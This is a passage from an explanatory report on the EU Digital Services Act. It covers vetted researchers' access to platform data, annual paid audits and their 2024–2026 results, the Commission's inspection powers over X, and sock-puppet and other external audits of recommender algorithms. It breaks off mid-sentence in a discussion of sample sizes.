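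The courts can act faster, as DRI's second case shows, but they grant emergency orders only in urgent cases. An election provides an obvious deadline. A study of how videos affect teenagers' sleep over several years does not, so the researchers would probably have to bring ordinary proceedings, which take much longer. Peers notes that the EU's courts have also not settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA against platforms.

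Several terms in Article 40(12) remain vague. No EU-wide rule defines "undue delay", although the Higher Regional Court suggested that applying a few weeks before the data is needed should be enough. The DSA does not say whether "publicly accessible" data includes deleted posts or hidden fields. Researchers also do not know how far they can reuse the data, for example in a later article unrelated to systemic risk.

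Marsh and Seiling expect platforms to base more refusals on an applicant's data protection measures or independence, now that the Commission has rejected X's arguments about location and affiliation. Coordinators apply similar conditions when they decide who may see internal data, so their decisions could become useful precedents. Those decisions will be less useful to a researcher who has access but receives incomplete data, because neither the Commission nor a court has yet decided how complete the data must be.

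## Vetted researchers' access to internal data

Public posts show what people published before an election, but not who saw each post or why the software chose it for them. Platforms keep that information in internal records. Article 40(4) of the DSA lets approved researchers obtain such records from very large platforms to study systemic risks and what the platforms do about them. A national regulator now decides who qualifies, rather than the company being studied.

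The Commission set out the detailed procedure in a delegated act, a type of secondary EU law, adopted in July 2025 and in force since 29 October 2025. By mid-September 2026, the procedure had not led to any approvals.

### What only internal records can show

The European Commission's delegated act, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), gives examples of the data that researchers can request. Most of this data has never been available to outsiders.

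| Internal data | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Records of what each user saw and how they reacted | Whether teenagers who saw diet videos had looked for them first |
| Data that the recommender system uses to personalise a feed | Why two people see different posts |
| Results of tests of new features | What a change in the ranking did to the posts people saw |
| Logs of changes to moderation systems, and archives of moderated posts | What was in posts that have vanished from the research APIs |
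| Advertising prices, such as the cost per click | What a party paid to reach voters, which the public archives omit |
| Prices and quantities of goods sold | Whether shoppers paid different prices for the same product |

Platforms often run A/B tests, in which one randomly chosen group of users gets a new version of the software while another keeps the old one. The results may be the most valuable internal data for researchers. If a platform had tested two weights for replies in its ranking algorithm, 5 on one group and 2 on the other, the results would separate the effect of the weight from that of a routine update. Researchers can't do this from the order of posts on a screen. The results might also show what the company knew when it chose between the two weights.

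Researchers may also request any other type of data that meets the legal conditions, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a set of answers from Ireland's coordinator.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a team at a university in Madrid wants to find out whether TikTok's feed steers teenagers towards videos about extreme diets. It first has to consider whether public data would be enough. If it requests data that is also available elsewhere, it must justify the request, for example by showing that the other source is unreliable. It could cite the audits that found videos missing from TikTok's research API.

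The team then reads TikTok's data catalogue. Every very large platform must publish a catalogue that describes the data researchers can request, how the data is organised and how the platform suggests giving access to it. The catalogue need not be complete, and the team may request data that is not in it.

Applications go through an online portal that the Commission runs. Each one covers a single platform, so a comparison of TikTok and YouTube requires two. Article 40(8), which the law firm reproduces in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, sets seven conditions. Four of them also apply to public data: independence from commercial interests, disclosed funding, data security and a demonstrated need for the data. The other three require researchers to:

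- belong to a research organisation
- use the data to study systemic risks in the EU and platforms' measures against them
- commit to publishing their results free of charge.

A civil society group can count as a research organisation if it does scientific research in support of its public-interest mission. The researchers can also be based outside the EU.

TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, so Coimisiún na Meán decides on the application. The team can apply there directly or go through Spain's coordinator, which would make a non-binding initial assessment and forward the file to Dublin. Coimisiún na Meán encourages researchers in the EU to start with their home coordinator, partly because a national authority is better placed to judge whether a local institute qualifies.

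Coimisiún na Meán has 80 working days, about 16 weeks, to either send TikTok a reasoned request (a formal demand for specified data) or tell the team why it will not. It can take longer if it gives reasons and sets a new date.

The reasoned request states when access begins and ends and how the team will get the data. TikTok might send files or open an API. For sensitive material, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a computer system where the researchers can analyse the data but not take it away. TikTok or another company may run that system. The coordinator also publishes a summary of the request on the portal.

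TikTok then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it does not have the data, or if giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative that would still serve the research. According to the delegated act's recitals, commercial considerations may justify stricter conditions of access but not an automatic refusal.

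If TikTok disagrees with the coordinator's answer, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, which it can extend |
| Platform asks for changes to the reasoned request | 15 days |
| Coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days |
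| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |
| Platform confirms that it has given access | 3 working days |

If each side uses all its time, the Madrid team will wait nearly eight months for a final answer, or just under five if the coordinator declines mediation. An extension would lengthen the wait, and a lawsuit could too. According to the law firm Matheson's guide, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a platform that thinks the researchers are entitled to no data may have to appeal under Irish law as soon as it receives the reasoned request, because the deadlines are tight.

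Platforms have less scope to cite privacy law against requests for internal data than against requests for public data. According to the recitals, Article 40(4) creates a legal obligation to provide the data specified in a reasoned request, and the GDPR allows companies to process personal data to meet a legal obligation. The researchers still need their own legal basis and must show that they have assessed the risks to the people in the data.

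TikTok must also supply the documents the team needs to understand the data, such as codebooks that explain each field. It cannot add conditions, like Meta's rule on deleting withdrawn posts, unless the reasoned request provides for them.

Vetted researchers cannot reuse the data for a second project or show it to journal peer reviewers. They must apply again if they need more time or want to add a colleague. The coordinator can end their access if they stop meeting the conditions, after giving them a chance to respond.

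The ban on sharing data with reviewers makes errors harder to catch, which matters when the findings may influence how regulators treat a company. Another team could use the published summary to request the same data and check the results, but it would have to go through the whole procedure itself.

### The first year

Coimisiún na Meán expected heavy demand for data access. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) covered 116 researchers, most of them at universities, between March and May 2025. Of these, 103 planned to file a total of 602 applications within a year of Article 40 access starting, 448 of them in the first six months. Of the 27 who had applied to a platform's own data access scheme, only two received all the data they wanted.

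Coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, after more than six months. Most concerned social media, and their topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

The survey probably overstated demand, because it spread through networks of interested researchers and stating a plan takes little effort. Coimisiún na Meán itself called the figures "indicative rather than definitive". But if each of the 103 had filed one application, coordinators would have received more than twice as many as they did. The work involved probably put many of them off. In the survey, 58% named funding as a barrier, 47% named the application process, and 43% worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying platforms.

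On 16 September, Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS told a conference in Hamburg that coordinators had not yet approved any application for internal data, according to a summary of her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns 2026). She said that coordinators review applications very closely and go through several rounds with researchers before they even consider approval. By the date of the talk, the standard 80 working days had passed for every application in the May count, so unless the applicants had withdrawn, coordinators must have refused those applications, extended the time limit or missed it.

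The delay so far has occurred before any platform had to act. Platforms receive a reasoned request only after an approval, so as of September nobody knew how often they would ask for changes, cite trade secrecy or go to court. The Commission is responsible for making platforms comply, but it could enforce only peripheral duties, such as publishing a catalogue.

The requirements are also still changing. Coimisiún na Meán first published guidance for applicants in February 2026, almost four months after the portal opened. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* page now links to a third version, from December.

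### Goanta and Iamnitchi's refusal

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi belonged to a team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities. The team wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Commission had opened an investigation into TikTok over election risks in December 2024, so the topic plausibly concerned a systemic risk.

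The team applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. It asked for some public posts that TikTok's API did not reliably supply. It also asked for internal material, including posts that users had reported, records of videos shared outside the app and TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its rules. Coimisiún na Meán refused the application on 19 February 2026.

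Goanta and Iamnitchi, in *If at first you don’t succeed*, report that the application failed on five of the seven conditions:

- It did not prove that the researchers belonged to research organisations.
- It said too little about their independence from commercial interests.
- It did not show that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
- It did not justify the data and the period requested.
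- It did not explain well enough what they would publish, given the privacy concerns.

By elimination, it met only two conditions, those on funding disclosure and the purpose of the research. Coimisiún na Meán evidently accepted the research topic but found the evidence for the other conditions inadequate.

The first failure occurred even though all three researchers worked full time at universities, because they had submitted documents in a language other than English or Irish. Coimisiún na Meán assesses documents only in those two languages, although applicants may file them with a coordinator in another country. Goanta and Iamnitchi call this an oversight on their part, but the procedure made the mistake easy to make. The Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* lets the regulator ask for additional information before it decides, and a request for translations could have solved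 the problem. The Act also gives refused applicants 14 days to request a review.

The other four failures are harder to attribute to procedure. The team had based its security and data management plans on those that had won it research grants, and concluded that this standard was too low. Researchers write grant applications largely for other academics, but under Article 40 they ask an authority for a decision that a company can challenge in court, so the authority needs evidence for each point. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to treat an Article 40 application as one made by their university, and to involve its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. If several universities take part, they may need contracts that settle who is liable for a leak.

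Goanta and Iamnitchi also think they applied too early, before the guidance came out. They warn that poorly prepared applications waste the time of an authority with a long queue. Two members of the team had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on this procedure, so most other applicants would have known less about it.

This single case, reported by the people who lost it, cannot show how coordinators treat applications in general, but it suggests that a good research question and a university post are not enough to get access. The extra work will also favour large universities. In the Irish survey, 33% of researchers named a lack of infrastructure and legal resources at their organisation as a barrier.

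### Asking for data that nobody outside has seen

Applicants must describe the data they want, including its format and scope, and show that they need it. This is hard when they have never seen the data. Weller advised researchers to imagine what a platform might record about its users and posts, and called the catalogues meant to help them underdeveloped and highly superficial.

The procedure therefore suffers from the information asymmetry it is meant to reduce. The Madrid team might ask how long each teenager watched each diet video. If TikTok stores that figure only as a daily average, it can reply that it does not have the data. If TikTok has a better measure under a name the team would never guess, the team may not find out. The duty to propose an alternative helps only with the first problem, where TikTok would have to offer the daily average or something else that serves the purpose.

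The DSA also does not define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take advantage of this by limiting the word to predefined sets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. Researchers who study texts, images or working practices need other kinds of material. For example, Goanta and Iamnitchi requested internal guidelines, but a platform could argue that a rulebook for moderators is a document and not data.

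The text of the delegated act supports the researchers in this argument. Its examples include individual users' histories, which are neither aggregated nor necessarily anonymous, and data on moderation "systems and processes", which could well cover a rulebook. A coordinator can also demand data that is missing from the catalogue. But the act's broad definition will be of little use until a coordinator applies it in a request.

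Published summaries should make applying easier over time. Once one team has obtained watch times from TikTok, others will know that the data exists and how a successful applicant described it. Even a few early approvals could therefore help many later applicants. Until then, new applicants have to guess what data exists and how to describe it.

### Why regulators are strict

Regulators have good reasons for caution. In the Irish survey, 34% of researchers expected to request data that directly identifies people, and 53% wanted data in which codes replace names. The GDPR treats coded records as personal data because someone with additional information could link them to a person. A teenager's viewing history could reveal an eating disorder even without a name.

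The researchers' plans for handling such data did not always match its sensitivity. Two thirds thought an API would suit their research, while only a third expected to use a secure environment run by a platform, and an equal share expected to use one run by a third party. Only 39% had access to a secure environment. Coimisiún na Meán wants applicants to request the smallest amount of data that will answer their question, in the least identifiable form, and to keep it for as short a time as possible.

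The Cambridge Analytica scandal is also a reason to check more than an applicant's employer. Aleksandr Kogan's university post would have satisfied the requirement to belong to a research organisation, but the checks on commercial interests, security and purpose might have stopped him.

Coordinators also have to consider legal challenges from platforms. Matheson expects case law to develop quickly and lists the questions an Irish decision can raise, from trade secrets and data protection to whether a project contributes to understanding a systemic risk. If a court struck down the first reasoned request because the coordinator had not checked the evidence, later applicants would suffer too. Goanta and Iamnitchi, despite their refusal, accept that data this sensitive needs strict safeguards.

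These reasons are strongest for personal data and much weaker for a request such as monthly counts of removed videos by language. Coimisiún na Meán acknowledges that anonymous, aggregated data may carry less risk, and a coordinator can set lighter conditions for access to it. But the same seven conditions and 80-day limit apply to every request. A quicker procedure for low-risk data would give researchers useful data sooner and give coordinators practice before they handle requests for viewing histories. Researchers can help by starting with low-risk requests, although many of the most important questions about feeds need individual records.

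### Plans in the UK and the United States

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to create a system through which researchers studying online safety can obtain information from online services. As of September 2026, the government had not decided how the system would work, so British researchers could not use the Act to demand information from platforms. They can apply under the DSA, but only to study risks in the EU.

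The Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, an independent group set up by a public research programme, published its proposals on 9 September 2026. *Final report* (Gardener, 2026) summarises the taskforce's three recommended routes. The first is clearer guidance on scraping public data for research in the public interest. The second is common standards for data donation, in which users give researchers their own platform data. The third and most ambitious is a statutory data intermediary, an independent body that would help to accredit researchers and manage secure access to platforms' data.

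The intermediary could avoid some of the EU's difficulties. An EU approval covers one project on one platform, and each team has to arrange its own safeguards or rely on those the coordinator specifies. A British intermediary could accredit a researcher once for several projects and run one secure environment for everyone. It would also learn what data platforms store, which would help applicants who do not know what to ask for. But it would take time to set up. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, notes that its governance, funding, technical design and relationship with platforms are all undecided. The taskforce therefore recommends building it in stages while improving scraping and data donation. The government does not have to follow these recommendations.

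Senators from both parties have reintroduced the US equivalent, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but Congress has not passed it. The 2023 version would have let researchers submit projects to the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research. If the agency approved a project, platforms would have had to provide the data, and the FTC could have taken action against those that refused. An agency that routinely judges research proposals would have made the first decision, whereas Coimisiún na Meán is a media regulator that had to hire academics for the task.

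If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Meanwhile, American researchers can apply for data under the DSA, but like their British colleagues, they would have to show that their research concerns risks in the EU. In the Irish survey, 13% of the researchers worked in the United States.

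## Paid auditors and regulators' inspection powers

Auditors have been examining platforms' internal systems since the DSA's first year, while researchers wait for internal data. Article 37 requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met all its duties under the Act and any codes of conduct it has signed. Regulators can also demand data and explanations, or enter a company's offices.

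### Hiring the auditor

The platform chooses its auditor, signs the contract and pays the bill. Article 37 tries to keep the auditor independent in three ways:

- The firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, or do so in the next 12.
- Its fee cannot depend on the result.
- It cannot audit the same platform under the DSA for more than ten years in a row.

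The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules for these audits. Related services include advice on internal controls and content moderation work, but a firm that audits the company's accounts may still audit the platform. The platform must not influence the auditor's methods. It must also give the auditor access to its data, computer systems, testing environments and premises, and let the auditor question staff. This access is much wider than any researcher gets.

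For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion with "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. The conclusion is positive if the platform complied and negative if it did not. "Positive with comments" means that the platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks the platform uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor then gives an overall opinion on whether the platform met its legal duties. This opinion must be negative if any conclusion is negative.

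Unless the overall opinion is fully positive, the platform must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month in an audit implementation report. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes what it will do instead. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, along with the implementation report.

### Testing a feed

Suppose an auditor must check whether a video platform's non-profiling feed ignores what users have watched, as Article 38 requires. The platform first explains how the feed works, how it checks its own compliance and which benchmarks it uses. The auditor then estimates three risks: that such a system breaks the rule, that the platform's checks miss the breach, and that the auditor misses it too. All three are high if engineers change the feed every week.

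The auditor next decides how much error would matter, for example a fault in 1% of sessions. It reads the log of software changes to see whether anyone checked each update before release, and it analyses records of what the feed showed.

It can also run an experiment. Two test accounts with the same age, language and location spend a week on the profiled feed, where one is used to watch only football videos and the other only baking videos. Both then switch to the feed without profiling at the same time. If the first account is still shown more football than the second, its history is probably still affecting the feed.

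Testing one pair of accounts proves little, so the auditor repeats the test across countries, devices, age groups and dates. If 300 randomly chosen sessions contain no fault, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true fault rate is below 1%, because a system with a 1% fault rate would produce 300 clean sessions only about 5% of the time. The regulation does not set a percentage for reasonable assurance, but it requires auditors to justify their sample sizes.

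Test dates matter as much as the number of sessions. If a faulty update was live for one week of the year, tests on a single random day would have a 2% chance of catching it.

Auditors do not always have to run such an experiment. Article 10 of the regulation requires them to test the platform's internal controls and analyse evidence for every duty, but they must test the algorithm itself only if they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary. The regulation's non-binding introductory recitals recommend tests of algorithmic systems, including scraping and attempts to make the live system fail.

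*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors handled these duties in four reports from the first round. For YouTube, the accounting firm EY changed the settings and inspected the recommendations before and after. For Facebook and Instagram, EY reported that users could select their preferred option at any time and that the control was easy to reach. For TikTok, KPMG wrote that it could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the platform's systems to tell whether the settings had worked throughout the period.

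TikTok's auditor reached negative conclusions where it admitted such limits, while the other platforms' auditors reached positive ones despite similar difficulties. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

In the Bits of Freedom case, Facebook and Instagram dropped a user's choice of feed. An auditor would catch this fault by closing and reopening the app, but checking only that the feed control exists would miss it.

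### The results for 2024 and 2025

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Among social media platforms, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). X hired FTI Consulting. Only X and AliExpress had changed auditors by the second round.

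KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the results of the first two rounds of audits. KPMG also sells these audits, so it has an interest in how the market is perceived.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 16 | 19 |
| Positive conclusions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
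| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The shares for individual duties add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion.

The overall opinions look much worse than the individual conclusions because failing a single duty makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform had an independent 6% chance of failing each of 60 duties, it would pass all of them only about 2% of the time. A negative overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how well a platform complies. In 2025 only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating them on so many points.

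The results for individual duties in 2025 are more informative.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided, and how to challenge it | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Explain the main parameters of rankings | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a feed without profiling | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
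| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Give researchers public data | 67% | 10% | 0% | 24% |

Auditors most often failed platforms on the duty to give notice on time, which is easy to check. They were far more likely to add comments than to find a breach when they audited the broad duty to assess systemic risks. Even when they passed a platform's explanation of its rankings, they often remarked that it included too little detail about how the parameters were weighted.

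No auditor failed a platform on researchers' access to public data, although the Commission had issued preliminary findings against Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on that duty about a month before the audit reports came out. The audits gave the public little warning of the problem, though they do not directly contradict the Commission's findings where auditors declined to reach a conclusion.

### The 2026 round and Pornhub

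Platforms began publishing the third round of reports in late November 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the early ones on 1 December, when some were still missing, so complete totals are not yet available. The third round also adds the Code of Conduct on Disinformation to the scope, as Compact explains in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

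FTI Consulting found for the second year running that Pornhub does not comply with its duty to protect minors. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of every visitor to its site. FTI rejected its argument that age checks would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk.

Both of Pornhub's concerns are reasonable, but neither addresses the auditor's question of whether the site's own measures protect children who try to use it. As an auditor, FTI can repeat its finding every year, but it cannot order Pornhub to do anything or fine it for refusing.

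In March 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Pornhub, Stripchat and two other adult sites had failed to protect minors, partly because they had not assessed the risks thoroughly enough, as Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying*. This supports FTI's judgement of Pornhub but conflicts with Stripchat's audit from a few months earlier, the only fully positive audit of any platform in 2025. If the Commission's view stands, Stripchat had broken one of the Act's most prominent rules.

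### Whether a paid auditor can be independent

X provides the clearest evidence that platforms can escape a critical auditor. In 2024 its auditor, FTI, concluded that X had broken its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Among other faults, X had not properly examined how its recommender system and advertising affected those risks. It had also treated its policy of showing borderline posts to fewer people instead of removing them only as a safeguard, though the policy might also create risks.

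X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's open investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. X then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was investigating. Albert (2025) asks in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* whether the system already suffers from "audit capture", in which auditors come to serve the companies that pay them.

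X's motive for changing auditors is unproven, and the DSA allows platforms to do so. A rule that stopped companies from replacing a bad auditor would cause its own problems. But the only auditor to fail a client on systemic risk in the first round lost that client, and any firm hoping to win this work can see that.

Auditors gave negative overall opinions to 19 of the 23 platforms that paid them in 2025, so they are evidently willing to make some criticisms of their clients. But much of the criticism concerned late notices and incomplete reports, which a platform can fix at little cost. Changing a recommender system that keeps people watching could cost far more, and auditors found no breaches of the ranking duties that year.

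Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their accounts, but those auditors work within a system developed over decades. Shareholders normally appoint them, detailed accounting standards define terms such as revenue, and public authorities inspect the quality of their work. DSA auditors have no comparable standards, and no authority regularly inspects their audits.

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the regulator, Ofcom, can appoint a "skilled person" to report on a platform, or require the platform to appoint one that Ofcom has nominated or approved. The platform pays either way, which spares taxpayers the cost without letting the platform pick its own examiner. Ofcom uses the power case by case, whereas every very large platform in the EU undergoes an audit every year.

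### Audits without agreed benchmarks

The EU regulation directs auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform supplies. If a platform meets a weak benchmark, the auditor can note the weakness in a comment, but under the recitals the conclusion still counts as positive.

The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. In Meta's first audits, EY took the user's stated age as the test, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 counted as an adult. Meta showed no advertisements at all to users it identified as minors, which strongly protects children who give their real age but not those who claim to be adults.

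Auditors also interpret the same rule differently. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors checked eight platforms popular with influencers for compliance with the duty to let users label sponsored posts. All eight passed, although the auditors disagreed about what the duty meant and some checked it more rigorously than others. Auditors' grades vary too. The 2025 report on Google Play (Google, 2025) labels some negative conclusions "partial compliance" and separates faults the company has fixed from those it has not.

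X's 2025 result is harder to explain. According to KPMG, X received a negative overall audit opinion because of the number of open investigations, even though it received no negative conclusion on any individual duty. Under the regulation, the overall opinion is negative when at least one conclusion is negative. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position but received no overall opinion.

The Commission could best address these problems by saying more clearly what it expects. In its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, for example, it said that asking users to state their age is not enough. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now measure their child protection against the guidelines, which makes it harder for a platform to set itself an easy test. Solarova and colleagues warn that very rigid standards may not suit different platforms or keep up with changing algorithms.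 That is a good reason to standardise outcomes, such as whether a user's choice of feed persists, and let auditors decide how to test them.

### Paperwork and effects

A platform must assess risks before launching any new feature likely to have a critical effect on them. In the first round of audits, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do such an assessment. Albert points out that this meant the auditors did not have to say whether a specific feature had needed one.

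The written rules require auditors to judge whether a platform's measures against systemic risks are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and to compare how the platform addressed the risks before and after it introduced the measures. To assess a policy on diet videos, for example, an auditor would need to know whether teenagers saw fewer harmful videos after it took effect, not just that the policy exists.

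Auditors can fairly reply that a company needs a working process before anyone can judge its results, and that the first round had few precedents. That reply will become less convincing with each round. KPMG reports that most platforms now have a general framework for assessing risks, but many of the comments in 2025 still asked for better documents, especially on new products.

### Duties under investigation

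The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors in many cases not to give a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating. For this reason, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no conclusion on systemic risk in the first round of audits.

The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them, and notes that the lawyer Daniel Holznagel doubts whether the law permits the practice. The regulation lets an auditor explain why it could not reach reasonable assurance. But an auditor never knows what evidence others hold, and FTI reached conclusions about X while the Commission was investigating it.

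The practice leaves the public without an outside opinion on the duties that cause the most concern, possibly for years if an investigation leads to appeals. The Commission loses less because it can obtain the evidence itself.

### What regulators can demand

Two of the regulators' powers come from Article 40, which also governs researchers' access. Under Article 40(1), the Commission or the national coordinator in the country where the platform is based can demand the data it needs to check compliance. Under Article 40(3), either can require the platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. A platform can tell the public only that "replies count for more than likes", but it must give regulators more detail when they ask.

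The Commission has further powers over very large platforms:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 67 | Demand information about a suspected breach from the platform or others who may know of it, including its auditor |
| 69 | Enter premises, copy records and require explanations of algorithms and business practices |
| 72 | Order access to databases and algorithms, and require the platform to keep documents |

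Under Article 67, the Commission can ask a platform for information through a simple request, which the platform may leave unanswered, or a formal decision, which it must answer. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for giving a false or misleading answer to either, or for refusing an inspection. It can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply with a formal demand.

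KPMG found that the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the DSA by January 2026. Systemic risk was the most common subject, followed by recommender systems. Fifteen of the requests led to investigations.

These powers avoid several weaknesses of the audit. The platform does not choose the inspector or set the benchmark, and the Commission can ask more questions when an answer is vague. It can also appoint outside experts or auditors to help. But its staff supervise 28 services and have to know what to look for in systems that thousands of engineers have built.

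The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency gives technical help to the European Commission's enforcement staff. It opened in Seville in 2023 as part of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. Its specialists analyse platforms' documents and test their systems, while the enforcement staff decide whether a company has broken the law.

### The January 2025 measures on X

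The Commission had been investigating X for more than a year when it ordered a closer look at its recommender system on 17 January 2025. It was examining recent changes to the algorithm, the prominence of certain accounts and the moderation of posts, Armangau (2025) reports in *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms*. The Commission took three measures, which EUbusiness sets out in *EU expands probe into X under Digital Services Act*:

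- X had until 15 February to hand over internal documents about the recommender system and recent changes to it.
- X had to keep documents about future changes to the system's design and operation until 31 December 2025, unless the investigation ended sooner.
- X had to give the Commission access to some of its commercial APIs, so that officials could study moderation and how far accounts' posts spread.

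The measures complement one another. Suppose that posts from a group of accounts suddenly reach twice as many people. Data from the API could show when the jump happened and whether similar accounts also had one, but not whether X caused it. The internal documents could show that an engineer had changed a ranking weight that week, who had asked for the change, and what effect tests had predicted.

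In a request for information, the regulator has to describe what it wants, but the order to keep documents covered a whole category of records before anyone knew which would matter. Without it, X could have deleted drafts and test results as a matter of routine. The order's dates probably also cover much of the work on the system whose code X released in January 2026. X did not release the weights, but the Commission can still demand them.

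The measures were less suited to preventing immediate harm. X's deadline fell eight days before Germany's parliamentary election, which left little time to analyse the documents or act on them. The Commission fined X that December for breaching other duties, and the investigation into systemic risk remained open. Outsiders could not use the documents in the meantime because the Commission must not disclose confidential business information, and it publishes even its final decisions in edited form.

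## Testing an algorithm from outside

Researchers, journalists and consumer groups can test a platform's algorithm without access to confidential documents by studying what the platform shows people. They have four main methods.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can prove | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet audit | Artificial accounts that follow fixed rules | A record of what the platform showed each account | That a difference between accounts changed the feed | The accounts don't behave like people |
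| Scraping | Public pages, which a program copies | Posts, profiles and visible counts | What was public at the time | It misses deleted and private posts |
| Data donation | Volunteers' own platform data | Histories of what real people saw and did | What those people saw | Volunteers differ from other users |
| Browser add-on that reorders a feed | Volunteers' live feeds, some of which researchers rearrange | Survey answers and online behaviour | That a new order changed how people felt or acted | It reaches mostly computer users willing to install software |

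### Sock-puppet audits

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create accounts that differ in one respect, such as the videos they watch, and compare what the platform recommends to each. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) points out that because researchers control the accounts, real users' habits do not obscure the algorithm's starting point.

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, created 21 accounts a week for 27 weeks and made them appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each partisan account spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party. For the next six days it watched whatever TikTok recommended. Control accounts skipped the day of partisan videos.

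Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more recommendations that matched their party than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 8% more videos from the opposing side than the Republican accounts did. Three language models labelled the videos by majority vote, using transcripts that were available for only 23% of the unique videos recommended.

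The design makes users' own choices an unlikely explanation, but it does not show why TikTok's system behaved this way. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for likes, views, shares, comments and followers, but they could not see how long real viewers watched each video. If people watched Republican videos for longer, a system designed without a political aim could still have recommended them more often.

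Only 323 of the 567 runs met the researchers' criteria, because TikTok blocked some accounts, internet connections failed and some pairs watched too few videos to compare. Tighter bot detection ended the study in November 2024, though the researchers had planned to continue until after the January inauguration.

An audit can also fail unnoticed if the platform never registers the interests that an account is supposed to have. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts and checked that TikTok's recommendations reflected each one's politics before comparing comments. Without that check, a finding of no difference might only mean that the training had not worked.

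In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated earlier audits more than three years after the first of them, which took about nine person-months of work. The earlier researchers had found that following a creator affected the feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video for longer had the strongest effect.

The researchers then used the GDPR to request the data that TikTok held on their accounts. The files listed almost every video the accounts had watched but omitted most of their likes and follows. Data from ordinary accounts used only on TikTok's website had the same gaps, while actions in the phone app appeared as expected. The weak effect of likes and follows may therefore reflect a quirk of the website. This casts some doubt on other audits too. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), which tests the phone app, reports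 that most earlier audits used the web version.

### How many observations a test needs

Suppose auditors want to know whether a change to a feed raised the share of diet videos from 10% to 12%. The number of independent observations they need in each group is approximately

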